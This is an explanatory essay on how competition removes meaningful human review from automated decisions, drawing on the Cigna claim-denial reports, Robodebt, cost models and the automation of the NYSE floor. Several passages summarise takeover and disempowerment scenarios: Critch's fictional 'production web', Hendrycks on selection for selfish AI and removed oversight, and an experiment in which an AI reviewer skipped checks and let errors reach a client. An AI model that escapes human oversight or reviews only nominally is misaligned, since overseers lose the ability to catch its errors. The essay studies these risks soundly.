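# How competition removes human judgment from automated decisions, and what has kept it in place

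## What counts as human judgment in an automated decision?

In an automated decision, a computer system works out all or most of the result from data about the case. Banks use such systems to approve loans, online platforms to remove posts, insurers to settle claims and armies to pick out targets. Organisations using them often keep a person in the process to catch the system's mistakes and answer for the outcome. That person adds expense and delay, so a competitor without one may be cheaper or faster. How much human judgment remains under this pressure depends partly on what counts as judgment, because a person can be present when a decision is made, and even sign it, without having decided anything.

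People can take part in an automated decision at several stages, as one medical claim shows. In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, and the claim went to Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. According to the news organisation ProPublica, which reported on Cigna's internal records in March 2023, a program compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests that Cigna accepted for it, and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. One of them signed the letter telling van Terheyden that the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although only a test could have documented one. Seven months after the blood was drawn, an outside doctor read the record and found the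 test justified, and Cigna paid.

People took part in this process when somebody wrote the list, when a doctor signed the letter, and twice more on appeal. The signature is disputed. Over two months in 2022, according to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors did not see patient files. Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. In a lawsuit that followed, the company called the story "misleading and inflammatory", and a judge sided with it in part, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

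Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. That makes the refusal a *reserved decision*, one that a rule allows only a human to make. A wrong refusal also creates an *externality*, a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker, because the patient pays the bill or spends months contesting it. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so most of its wrong refusals would have gone unchallenged.

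### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's role in an automated decision, such as "human in the loop", describe where the person is relative to a loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces that phrase to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, which helps to explain why people use it for such different jobs.

Suppose a program flags a social media post as a threat of violence. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, so the platform removes the post only if a moderator agrees. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The program removes the post, and a moderator monitoring the removals can restore it. With the *human out of the loop*, no person reviews individual decisions before or as they take effect, though somebody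 may read a monthly report about them.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role. A person in the loop must contribute before any decision is made, while a person on the loop can stop or change a decision that is otherwise made by default. If a moderator goes to lunch, removals stop in the first arrangement and continue in the second. A well-known scale of automation puts a computer that acts "if the human approves" just one step below a computer that gives the human a short time to veto, but Baum and Laux argue that this step changes the person's role in kind.

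A veto also depends on *latency*, the delay between an event and the response to it. A person whose latency is longer than the time the machine allows cannot use the veto. Baum and Laux use a self-driving car to show that one person can hold several positions at once. The driver may have to confirm each lane change and may be able to overrule the route, but cannot correct an emergency stop as it happens and can only adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. One therefore has to ask whether a human is in the loop for a particular decision, rather than for the whole system.

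They also count periodic audits as a form of being on the loop. This seems too generous from the point of view of the person affected, because an audit may improve next month's decisions but happens after the patient has received the letter.

### What makes a review meaningful

A human in the loop who must click "approve" on every case may still exercise no judgment. *Meaningful review* is done by someone with the time, information, competence and authority to change the outcome. *Nominal review* is formal approval by someone who lacks at least one of these.

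Published lists of conditions differ a little. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, lists four in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): a means of intervening, relevant information, agency and "fitting intentions". It discusses time and expertise separately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes the overseer's willingness to act. An auditor or a court could look for evidence of all these conditions. The signs below come mostly from the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) and from *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software.

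| Condition | What the reviewer needs | Signs an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | At least as long as a competent person takes over such a case | Seconds per case; maximum caseload per shift; length of the queue |
| Information | The evidence, the machine's grounds and its degree of confidence, at the moment of decision | Share of files opened; gaps in the decision records |
| Competence | The ability to do the task without the machine | Results of tests with the system switched off; share of planted errors caught |
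| Authority | The power to change the result or halt the system, without reprisal | Override power in the job description; override rate; logged halt drills |

A reviewer can have some of these and lack the others. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Advisers had the formal power to change a category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that many advisers treated the computer's decision as final, while others treated its score as one part of a wider assessment, so whether the review was more than nominal depended on the adviser.

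Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against welfare claimants' reported income and sent out debt notices between 2016 and 2019, failed in a different way. According to the EDPS, staff had the power and the understanding to reject a wrong notice, but management set volume targets and many staff processed the notices without proper review. It is simpler to treat willingness to reject a notice as part of authority than as a fifth condition, since employees have only weak authority if using it makes them miss their performance targets.

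### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

An *override* is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. Override rates are simple to collect but easy to misread. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The recommendations may have been good, or the officers may have stopped questioning them.

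A low override rate can mean that the machine rarely errs or that the reviewer rarely catches its errors. Suppose the machine errs in a share *e* of cases and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors. Leaving aside overrides of correct results, the override rate is *e* × *c*. The rate is 0.1% if the machine errs once in 1,000 cases and the reviewer catches every error, but it is also 0.1% if the machine errs in 5% of cases and the reviewer catches one error in fifty. Distinguishing these cases requires a separate measurement of *e* or *c*. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that if an audit has found errors and the operator has never overridden the machine, the operator "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says".

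An organisation can measure *c* by planting errors. Airport security uses a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and records whether the screener spots them. To measure *e*, the organisation has to audit results independently. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of *n* clean audits in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*q*. Showing with 95% confidence that a system errs less than once in 1,000 cases therefore takes about 3,000 audits without an error.

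*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies this rule to an experiment in which the reviewer was itself an AI model. When the model was told nothing about who had drafted a set of 20 briefs, it checked every line and corrected nothing, because the drafts were right. Its override rate was therefore the same as that of a reviewer that never looked. When the model over-rated the drafter, a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. The model corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it (20 of 20), and all 16 errors that escaped were in reviews where it had not looked up such a line. The experiment is weak evidence about people, because it tested one model following costs written into its prompt, but it suggests recording which evidence a reviewer opened as well as what the reviewer decided.

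A high rate of correction is not a sign of quality either. The EDPS advises that a system needing frequent correction should not be in use until its operator has fixed it.

### How many reviewers a queue needs

Time is the condition that an outsider can check with the least inside knowledge, because the check needs only three numbers. Suppose that a platform's software flags one million items a day, a proper review takes two minutes, and a reviewer has six working hours a day. Reviewing every item takes two million minutes, or about 33,333 hours, so the platform needs 5,556 reviewers on duty each day. If the queue runs all week and each reviewer works five days, the platform has to employ about 7,800.

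Now suppose that it employs enough people to have 500 on duty. Together they have 3,000 hours, or 10.8 seconds per item. Some items need no more than that. The EDPS points out that checking whether a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. At two minutes per item, the 500 could review 90,000 items, or 9% of the total. In the Cigna case, the doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter refused about 60,000 claims in one month. Reviewing them at two minutes each would have taken 2,000 hours, but it took about 20 hours if the average of 1.2 seconds per claim held for that doctor.

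How the platform handles the shortfall determines how human judgment is lost. It can remove the moderators and let the software act on everything it flags. Removing judgment outright in this way need not hurt anyone. Cigna, for example, said that its system automatically approved claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and few patients would want a doctor to delay those approvals.

It can also keep the moderators but give them 10.8 seconds per item, which makes the review of any difficult item nominal. This is harder to see from outside, since the staff and the signatures are still there. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its programmers to double their output. The share of code changes on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed near 50%. A silent approval may follow careful reading, so the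 override problem applies here too.

Or the platform can send the moderators the 90,000 items it considers most doubtful and leave the other 910,000 to the software. Somebody then has to choose the threshold. Choosing it is *relocated judgment*, human judgment that is no longer used to decide cases but to set the rules, thresholds or training of the system that decides them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to its list. Its staff estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, noted that it would "create a negative customer experience", and went ahead. Cigna had been paying all these claims without review, so nobody had been judging them individually before the change either.

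Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the list, told ProPublica that it let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny, and that everyone gains when insurers do not pay for unneeded care. Reviewing a claim individually had often cost more than the bill itself. A rule also treats similar cases the same way, which tired reviewers may not do. But the people who write a rule can only provide for the facts they think of, and nobody had provided for a patient whose deficiency was undocumented because he had not yet had the test. When judgment moves from reviewing cases to writing rules, such cases need a way to get back to a person. At Cigna they got back through an appeal, which the company expected one patient in twenty to make.

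### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Reviewers with enough time can still defer to the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It arises partly because people stop looking for contrary evidence once they have a computed answer, and the EDPS cites work on aviation in which time pressure made this worse. Experiments have found the effect even among experienced radiologists. People also agree with a system more readily when they see its answer before forming their own, as Mitchell and colleagues note. One remedy for work that is not urgent is to have reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the machine's. This takes them as long as an unaided decision, so it gives up much of what the automation had saved.

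In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation undermines the person who is supposed to supervise it. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then gets little practice and loses skill, while the first generation of supervisors relies on skills learned from manual control. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. The company also asks the operator to check a machine it installed because the machine did the job better. When the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible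 task". She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the most spending on human training.

Her remedies included a period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She warned against faking machine failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. The planted weapons at airports avoid this problem because they fake a threat rather than a machine failure. Her argument fits some reviewers better than others. A moderator with a full queue does not have to stay alert through long periods when little happens, and an insurance doctor can, in principle, reopen a file and think about it. Bainbridge allowed for the second case, writing that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers".

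## Why would competition push people out of decisions?

An organisation that took Bainbridge's advice would spend money on more training and regular practice for its reviewers, while its rivals might not. How much pressure this puts on the organisation to move away from human review depends on the kind of competition it faces.

### Four pressures and two other causes

In some markets only the fastest firm wins anything. If two trading firms notice that a share is underpriced, the first order to arrive gets the share and the second gets nothing, however carefully it was considered. People need at least a fraction of a second to react, so a firm that has a person review each order loses the trade to a rival that has automated. The next section describes researchers' measurements of such races in stock markets.

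Price competition puts less pressure on firms to remove people. If two lenders offer the same loan but one charges more because it pays loan officers, customers gradually leave the more expensive lender. How many leave depends on how much human review adds to the price. Fifty cents of review adds 2.5% to the cost of a $20 service and 50% to the cost of a $1 service.

Even a firm willing to pay for human review can have more decisions than it can find people to make. The platform in the earlier example needed more than 5,000 moderators on duty, and there may not be that many qualified people. Competition still matters, because a platform that limited uploads to what its staff could check would lose users to one that did not.

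Investors can push a company to drop human review even before it loses customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect investors to favour companies that grow by adding computers, since anyone with the hardware can copy a program, while an expert takes years to train. Suppose a company makes ten million decisions a year and spends 50 cents reviewing each. Dropping review adds $5 million to this year's profit. If investors value the company at twenty times its profit, that adds $100 million to its value, provided the losses from uncaught errors come later or investors overlook them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) report in *The AI Layoff Trap* that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Block's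 cuts weren't aimed specifically at reviewers, but investors who hear such a prediction may well ask other chief executives why they haven't made similar cuts.

Human review can also disappear for reasons that have little to do with competition. If a law requires banks to complete payments within ten seconds, a clerk cannot approve each one, even at a bank with no competitors. The machine may also decide better than its reviewers. If they introduce as many errors as they remove, even a monopoly with free labour should let them go. One test is whether the organisation would keep its reviewers if all its rivals had to keep theirs. If it would, competition is the cause.

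### When review pays for itself

A firm that cares only about its own profit will keep a person reviewing decisions when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *w* × *t* + *s*

The left side is the amount review saves per decision, where *e* is the machine's error rate, *d* is the net share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *L* is the firm's loss per error. The right side is the cost of review per decision, which is the wage rate *w* times the review time *t*, plus *s*, the average profit the firm loses per decision because customers will not wait. The share *d* is net because reviewers also add errors. For example, a reviewer who corrects 60% of the machine's errors but adds one new error for every ten the machine makes has a *d* of 0.5. For some tasks *d* may be zero or negative, as discussed in "Do people who stay in the loop improve the decisions?".

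Suppose a payments company uses software to block suspicious transfers. The software is wrong in 2% of cases, and each error costs the company $50 in refunds and lost business. If human review halves the number of errors, it saves 2% × 0.5 × $50, or $0.50 per decision. Review takes one minute, which also costs $0.50 at $30 an hour. If no customers mind waiting, the company breaks even on review. But if one customer in a thousand leaves for a faster rival, and the company loses $20 of profit each time, the cost of delay, *s*, is $0.02 per decision and review loses money.

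Suppose each wrongly blocked customer loses a further $200, perhaps because their rent is late. If everyone's losses are counted, review saves 2% × 0.5 × $250, or $2.50 per decision, which is five times what the reviewer costs. The company still drops the review, because the $200 is an externality and is not included in *L*.

With the same numbers and no lost sales, the company stops gaining from review once the error rate falls below 2%. If customers' losses are counted too, review is worth its cost until the error rate falls to 0.4%. Below that, removing the reviewer makes sense for everyone. Between 0.4% and 2%, removing the reviewer benefits the company but harms the public, and this would be true even if the company were a monopolist. Rivals widen this gap through *s*, but they can also narrow it, because customers who can leave after a bad decision raise *L*.

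A reviewer who hardly ever finds an error has little reason to keep looking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call the result the human-AI contracting paradox. As the machine improves, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply, according to Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of checking a case carefully at ten cents, and the company pays a bonus whenever the final result is right. If the machine errs in 2% of cases and a careful reviewer catches half the errors, attention raises the chance of a right result by one percentage point, so the bonus must be at least $10 to make the effort worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.2%, it must be at least $100. The company pays this bonus on nearly every case, since nearly every result would have been right anyway. *Overcoming the Incentive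 Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort at all grows without limit as the machine's error rate approaches zero.

No company would pay a reviewer $100 for a minute's reading, so in practice companies have to reward something other than accuracy. They could plant errors, as airports do, and pay reviewers for finding those. The paradox is therefore strongest where a firm cannot create convincing fake cases. A firm that can create them may still prefer to avoid the effort. Wharton lists relying entirely on the AI and accepting occasional failures as one rational response, along with delaying adoption or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

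Skill gets dearer to maintain as well. *The Institutional Window* (2026) uses a model in which people learn by working through the machine's failures and forget when they leave cases to the machine. To hold their skill constant, they must work a share of cases equal to

*h* = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the machine's failure rate, φ the speed of learning from failures and γ the speed of forgetting. If φ is ten times γ, people have to work half of all cases when the machine fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. The effect persists if checking a correct answer also teaches something, as long as it teaches less than diagnosing a failure. Practice on a simulator would weaken it, because a trainer can set the failure rate there. Still, the two models together mean that a firm with a very good machine faces a higher price for meaningful review just when review has fewer errors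 to catch, and nominal review remains cheap.

### A game between two firms

A firm's gain from dropping review depends on what its rivals do. Suppose two insurers of equal size, A and B, both have people review refusals, and each decides whether to continue. The table shows their yearly profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
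| **A drops review** | 13, 4 | 7, 7 |

If B keeps review, A earns 13 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 7 by dropping it and 4 by keeping it. Dropping review is a dominant strategy for A because it earns more whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both insurers therefore drop review and earn 7 each, although they could have earned 10 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither insurer is careless or short-sighted.

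If a regulator makes any firm with unreviewed decisions pay a liability charge of 4, a firm that drops review alone earns 9 instead of 13, and if both drop it they earn 3 each instead of 7. Each firm now earns more by keeping review, whether the other keeps it (10 against 9) or drops it (4 against 3), so both keep it and neither pays the charge. Any charge above 3 would work, because a firm gains 3 by dropping review when there is no charge. With a charge of 2, both insurers would still drop review, and each would earn 5.

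Much of the argument depends on the table's assumption that profits fall from 10 to 7 when all the insurers drop review. Profits might fall because the insurers compete away their savings in lower premiums, in which case customers gain what the insurers lose. They might also fall because wrongful refusals make people distrust insurance altogether, in which case hardly anyone gains. Or the insurers might keep their savings and earn 12 each without review, in which case they would face no dilemma and only the patients would lose. The firms' lobbying could help show which of these is happening. Firms that face the payoffs in the table should welcome a rule requiring all of them to keep review, while firms that profit when everyone drops it should oppose the rule.

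Two insurers that compete year after year can also sustain human review if each keeps it only as long as the other does. An insurer that drops review then gains 3 in extra profit once but loses 3 in every later year, so keeping it is worthwhile for a firm that values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. But each insurer must be able to tell whether the other's review is meaningful, and nominal review looks much the same from outside.

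Restraint becomes harder as the number of rivals grows. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas analyse a similar game for any number of firms, in which the shared damage is lost demand, because workers who lose their jobs to automation spend less on what the industry sells. If automating one job costs the industry $35 in sales, each of ten equal firms loses $3.50, while the firm that automated keeps the entire saving in wages. A monopolist would lose all $35. In one illustrative case with very many firms, the firms automate twice as many jobs as would maximise their joint profit. Of the six policies the paper compares, only a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss it causes rivals, brings automation back to the level that maximises joint profit. The model does not concern unreviewed errors, but the same arithmetic would apply to an industry in which one firm's mistakes damage trust in all of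 them.

### Cheap decisions and expensive checks

The payments company compared the costs for one kind of decision. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, do so for every task in an economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work.) In the simple version of their model, the cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power. The cost to verify the result is

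*c* = *w* × *f* / *S*

where *w* is the expert's wage, *f* the time it takes for the outcome to show whether the decision was right, and *S* the expert's experience. The delay *f* is milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler rejects and years for an investment in a new company. Firms automate a task when the machine costs less than a person's wage. They can afford to verify it when *c* is below a budget *B*, which corresponds to *e* × *d* × *L* in the review condition. This divides tasks into four zones.

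| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: machines work, people check | Runaway risk zone: machines work unchecked |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: people work, and others can check | Pure tacit zone: people work, and others must trust them |

Growth in computing power moves tasks from the lower row to the upper one, but nothing comparable moves them from the right column to the left, because experience comes from practice. In the model, experience settles at the hours of practice, real or simulated, divided by the rate of forgetting. If automation halves the hours of practice and no simulator replaces them, experience eventually halves and the cost of verification doubles. Junior staff are affected first, because machines take the routine work that used to train them. Senior staff face what Catalini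 and colleagues call the codifier's curse, in which their corrections become training data for the system that replaces them. In the model, a human-in-the-loop arrangement therefore decays unless somebody keeps paying to maintain it.

Some of this follows from how the model defines the cost of verification, which is the expert's wage multiplied by the delay before the outcome. Checking a ten-year investment therefore costs thousands of times more than checking a one-day trade, even if an expert reads both files in an hour. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the expert remains answerable until the outcome is known, but that is closer to a guarantor's role than a reviewer's. A Cigna doctor who opened a file could have spotted a bad refusal in minutes, without waiting to see what happened to the patient's health. The model is most convincing for decisions such as corporate strategy,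 where a competent reader cannot tell a good answer from a plausible one. Catalini and colleagues themselves say that mathematical proofs, by contrast, are much easier to check than to find, and that machines can work on them without people having to understand how.

A firm could also use one AI to check another, so verification would get cheaper as the price of computing fell. The paper warns that similar systems miss some of the same errors, so the measured error rate would fall while the real one rose. It assumes the size of this effect rather than estimating it. A firm could measure the effect in its own systems by planting errors for the checker to find.

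### From single markets to the whole economy

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to society as a whole. They think economies have served people tolerably well partly because companies and governments needed human workers, and that this will weaken as AI replaces them. They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to be at a serious disadvantage against those that hand over control, perhaps to the point of failure. This depends on a forecast that AI will make better and faster business decisions than people. Where its decisions really are better, some of the lost oversight would have done little good, but the worry is about decisions that benefit the company and harm others.

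They also point out that employers pay payroll taxes and follow minimum wage and safety rules when they hire a reviewer, but face few such costs when they run software. Part of *w* therefore comes from taxes and rules that a legislature could change.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reaches a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory. Natural selection operates wherever three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin hold: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects people to check AI outputs carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency", even if nobody wants that outcome, and companies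 that keep it will lose to those that remove it. But a long run without corrections, like a low override rate, may only mean that reviewers were not checking.

Hendrycks goes further and argues that selection will produce selfish AI systems. Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Breeders made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing, and people still decide which AI systems to develop and release. This is a strong reply to the claim about selfishness, but it is weaker on oversight because competing firms do the selecting, and a firm may well prefer an obedient system that needs no supervision.

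Where human review costs little, selection through growth alone is slow, and regulators would have decades to respond. Suppose that firms without review hold 10% of a market and grow 3% a year faster than the rest. They would need about 74 years to reach half the market. With a 20% advantage, they would need about 12. Selection becomes fast when managers copy a rival's methods without waiting to lose customers, or when the advantage is overwhelming, as it can be when firms compete on speed.

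The "production web", a story the AI researcher Andrew Critch first told in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), adds a mechanism that the two-firm game leaves out. In the story, companies buy software that helps managers, then let it replace the managers, because companies that hold back fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, power and transport begin to trade mainly with one another until they need no human suppliers or customers. Auditors cannot follow the transactions, boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve people, and the companies eventually use up resources that people need to live. Critch tells several versions, in which software replaces either managers or engineers first and banks are either bypassed or automate themselves, but all end the same way. He argues that competitive pressure can lead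 to the same result whoever takes each step, so correcting a single company or system may not change it.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes two pressures to automate. Companies automate to work faster internally, and they also prefer automated partners, because those close deals faster. Under the second pressure, a company that keeps human review loses more business as more of its partners drop it. For example, a builder whose manager takes a day to approve each order loses little while suppliers also take a day. Once the suppliers' software makes offers that expire after ten seconds, the manager can't approve any order in time. A firm that wanted to bring its reviewers back would have to find partners willing to wait. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds that people may by then have lost the skills to take over again.

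The production web is a fictional scenario. Its first steps require only that firms gain by being faster and that their partners reward them for it. Its ending requires much more, because a fully automated company could still follow its owners' wishes, and the owners of several such companies could agree to slow down. Both safeguards would have to fail, and governments would have to fail as well. Hendrycks concedes that sufficient economic and international coordination could stop the selection he describes.

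### What could stop the slide

A firm has more reason to keep human review if it must pay for other people's losses. If the payments company had to compensate each wrongly blocked customer in full, its loss per error would be $250 and review would save it $2.50 per decision. It would then keep its reviewer even if delay cost it as much as $1.99 per decision in lost sales. But customers have to notice the error and file a claim. If only one in twenty does, the share of patients that Cigna expected to appeal, the expected compensation is $10 per error. Review then saves $0.60 per decision, and the company would drop it if delay cost ten cents in lost sales. To restore the full incentive, a court would have to award each successful claimant twenty times the damage.

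It also matters what the firm is charged for. A charge on unreviewed decisions, like the one in the two-firm game, gives a firm a reason to hire someone who just clicks "approve". A charge on errors doesn't, and the firm can improve the machine instead if that is cheaper. Either charge has to apply to all competitors. In one version of the production web, countries with looser rules attract the automated companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind, so governments face the same competitive pressure as the insurers.

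Reputation, like liability, gives a firm a reason to avoid bad decisions, but it depends on customers rather than courts. Customers must be able to trace a bad result to the firm and go elsewhere, so reputation protects diners better than borrowers, who may never learn why a lender refused them. When buyers cannot tell checked work from unchecked work, they will not pay extra for checking, and Catalini and colleagues expect careful suppliers to lose out to cheap ones. For the same reason, they predict that a credible label such as "human-approved" will command a higher price. The firm can add that premium to the left side of the review condition, and in the example a few cents would save the reviewer's job. However, the label has to be hard to fake, and the customer has to be the person whom the decision affects. Employers buy much of America's health insurance and also pay for recruitment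 software, so the patients and job applicants whom a reviewer would protect often do not choose the product.

Weak competition only partly protects human review. A monopolist has more reason to keep reviewers, because it loses few sales to delay and bears all the damage its errors do to its own industry. But it still saves a wage by removing a reviewer, it still ignores losses that fall on outsiders, and its unhappy customers can't go elsewhere. Australia's welfare agency and the Polish job centres had no rivals, yet much of their review was nominal.

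## How did stock trading become too fast for people?

Share trading is the clearest example of a market where only the fastest firm wins. As late as 2006, people still did most of the trading in companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), and those companies made up nearly 80% of the value of the American stock market. In January 2005, the exchange took an average of 10.1 seconds to carry out a small order, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). By 2015, computers in London were beating one another to trades by a hundred-thousandth of a second or less.

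### What the specialist did

Each stock on the NYSE floor had one *specialist*, a dealer who ran trading in it from a fixed post. Brokers walked to the post with their customers' orders. In the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* (2010), one broker recalled competing with "30 or 40 people around you shouting."

Beunza and Millo (2015), in *Blended Automation*, describe a specialist they call Ryan, whom they watched at work in 2003. Ryan matched buyers with sellers by holding auctions, which could take up to 30 seconds. He gathered the orders together and looked for a single price, instead of filling each order as it arrived. Suppose the brokers at his post had brought these orders:

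| Price | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would sell | Shares that could trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | 1,200 | 700 | 700 |
| $20.50 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |
| $21.00 | 500 | 1,200 | 500 |

The most shares would trade at $20.50, so everyone would get that price, whatever the size of their order. Sellers would still have 400 shares unsold. The specialist could buy some with his own money, ask the brokers around him for more buyers, or slow things down until more buyers appeared. A former specialist described slowing things down as crowd control, in which he told frightened sellers to calm down and tried out prices on them one at a time.

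A computer can easily do the arithmetic in the table, but interpreting events is harder to automate. A broker who wants to sell a million shares worries possible buyers, because the seller may know something bad about the company. Ryan could ease that worry by hinting at who was trading and why. When a broker named Stefano came with a large order to buy, Ryan told him that the stock looked "a little heavy", meaning that many others were buying too and Stefano might do better to come back later. Another specialist told a broker there was "lots of machine buying, Morgan's a seller, Merrill has an interest".

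Specialists also enforced norms and had to follow the exchange's norms themselves. They had a duty to keep a "fair and orderly market", which meant buying when nobody else would, and the exchange gave new listings to those who behaved well. Ryan told Beunza and Millo that a floor official once praised him for a trade in which he lost money on twelve orders in a row before making some on the last.

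But Ryan saw orders that nobody else could see, and he traded for himself. Other specialists abused the same position. In 2003 investigators accused several firms of *front-running*, or trading ahead of a customer's order, and of stepping between a buyer and a seller who could have dealt directly. Specialist firms agreed to pay about $240 million to settle. The SEC also accused specialists of freezing the system that matched small orders automatically. Specialists told Beunza and Millo that they had to freeze it because nobody can collect orders for an auction while the price keeps moving. Customers had trouble telling whether a specialist was using his discretion to calm a panic or to cheat. A judge reversed the convictions of some leading specialists in 2006, but by then the scandal had strengthened the case for machines.

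### How the floor lost its trade

Island, an electronic trading venue founded in 1996, took away that discretion. Its software matched orders by *price-time priority*, which puts the best price first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. People had used their judgment to write this rule, but nobody decided who traded with whom, so no seller could favour a friend.

Other machines took over other parts of the specialist's job. Execution algorithms cut large orders into small pieces and sent them to the market over hours, so a fund no longer needed Ryan to find a buyer for a large block. Private venues called dark pools let funds trade large blocks without showing their orders publicly. High-frequency trading firms, which use fast computers to trade in large volumes, posted buying and selling prices, as specialists had done. But they had no duty to keep buying when prices fell.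 No machine took over the job of telling brokers what was going on.

An American rule still protected the NYSE floor by discouraging *trade-throughs*, in which one market carries out an order at a worse price than another market is displaying. WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) gives an example under the present version. If Exchange A displays an offer to sell at $29.99, Exchange B cannot complete a sale at $30.00 without first sending an order to A. The older version also covered prices quoted by people, so a fast market might have to wait for somebody on the floor to respond.

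The SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005), a package of rules for a national market system, ended that protection. Under the new rules, other markets had to respect a quotation only if a computer could trade against it "immediately and automatically". Beunza and Millo report that, in practice, the NYSE had to respond within one second from 2007, but its auctions could take 30 seconds. Manual auctions remained legal during the day, but rivals no longer had to wait for them. In October 2006 the NYSE opened its displayed prices to fully automatic trading.

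The New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 83% in 2003 to 27% in 2009. By 2010 about 1,500 people worked on the floor, half as many as ten years earlier. The exchange's own volume fell much less than its share, from about 1.7 billion shares a day in 2005 to 1.5 billion in 2009, calculated from the SEC's figures for market share and total trading. Total trading in NYSE stocks nearly tripled over the same period, and rivals took all of the growth.

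Beunza and Millo conclude that the NYSE automated because the law forced it to. The SEC called technology "a primary driver" of the wider change and its own regulation "an important impetus" for the change at the NYSE. The timing also suggests that regulation was important. The exchange still had 79% of the trading in January 2005, eight years after Island opened, and lost most of its share only after the SEC adopted the new rules.

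But trading floors elsewhere disappeared without those rules. London and Paris closed theirs before the NYSE automated. Shares listed on Nasdaq, the NYSE's main American rival, had traded by computer on many competing venues since the 1990s. The NYSE also kept losing business after it automated, partly because its system took 360 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to process an order and its rivals took about ten. Rivals also charged less, and some paid traders to post orders. Competition would probably have emptied the NYSE's floor anyway. The old rule had delayed this by making fast markets wait for slow ones, and the SEC chose when to end that requirement.

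### How much trading is automated now

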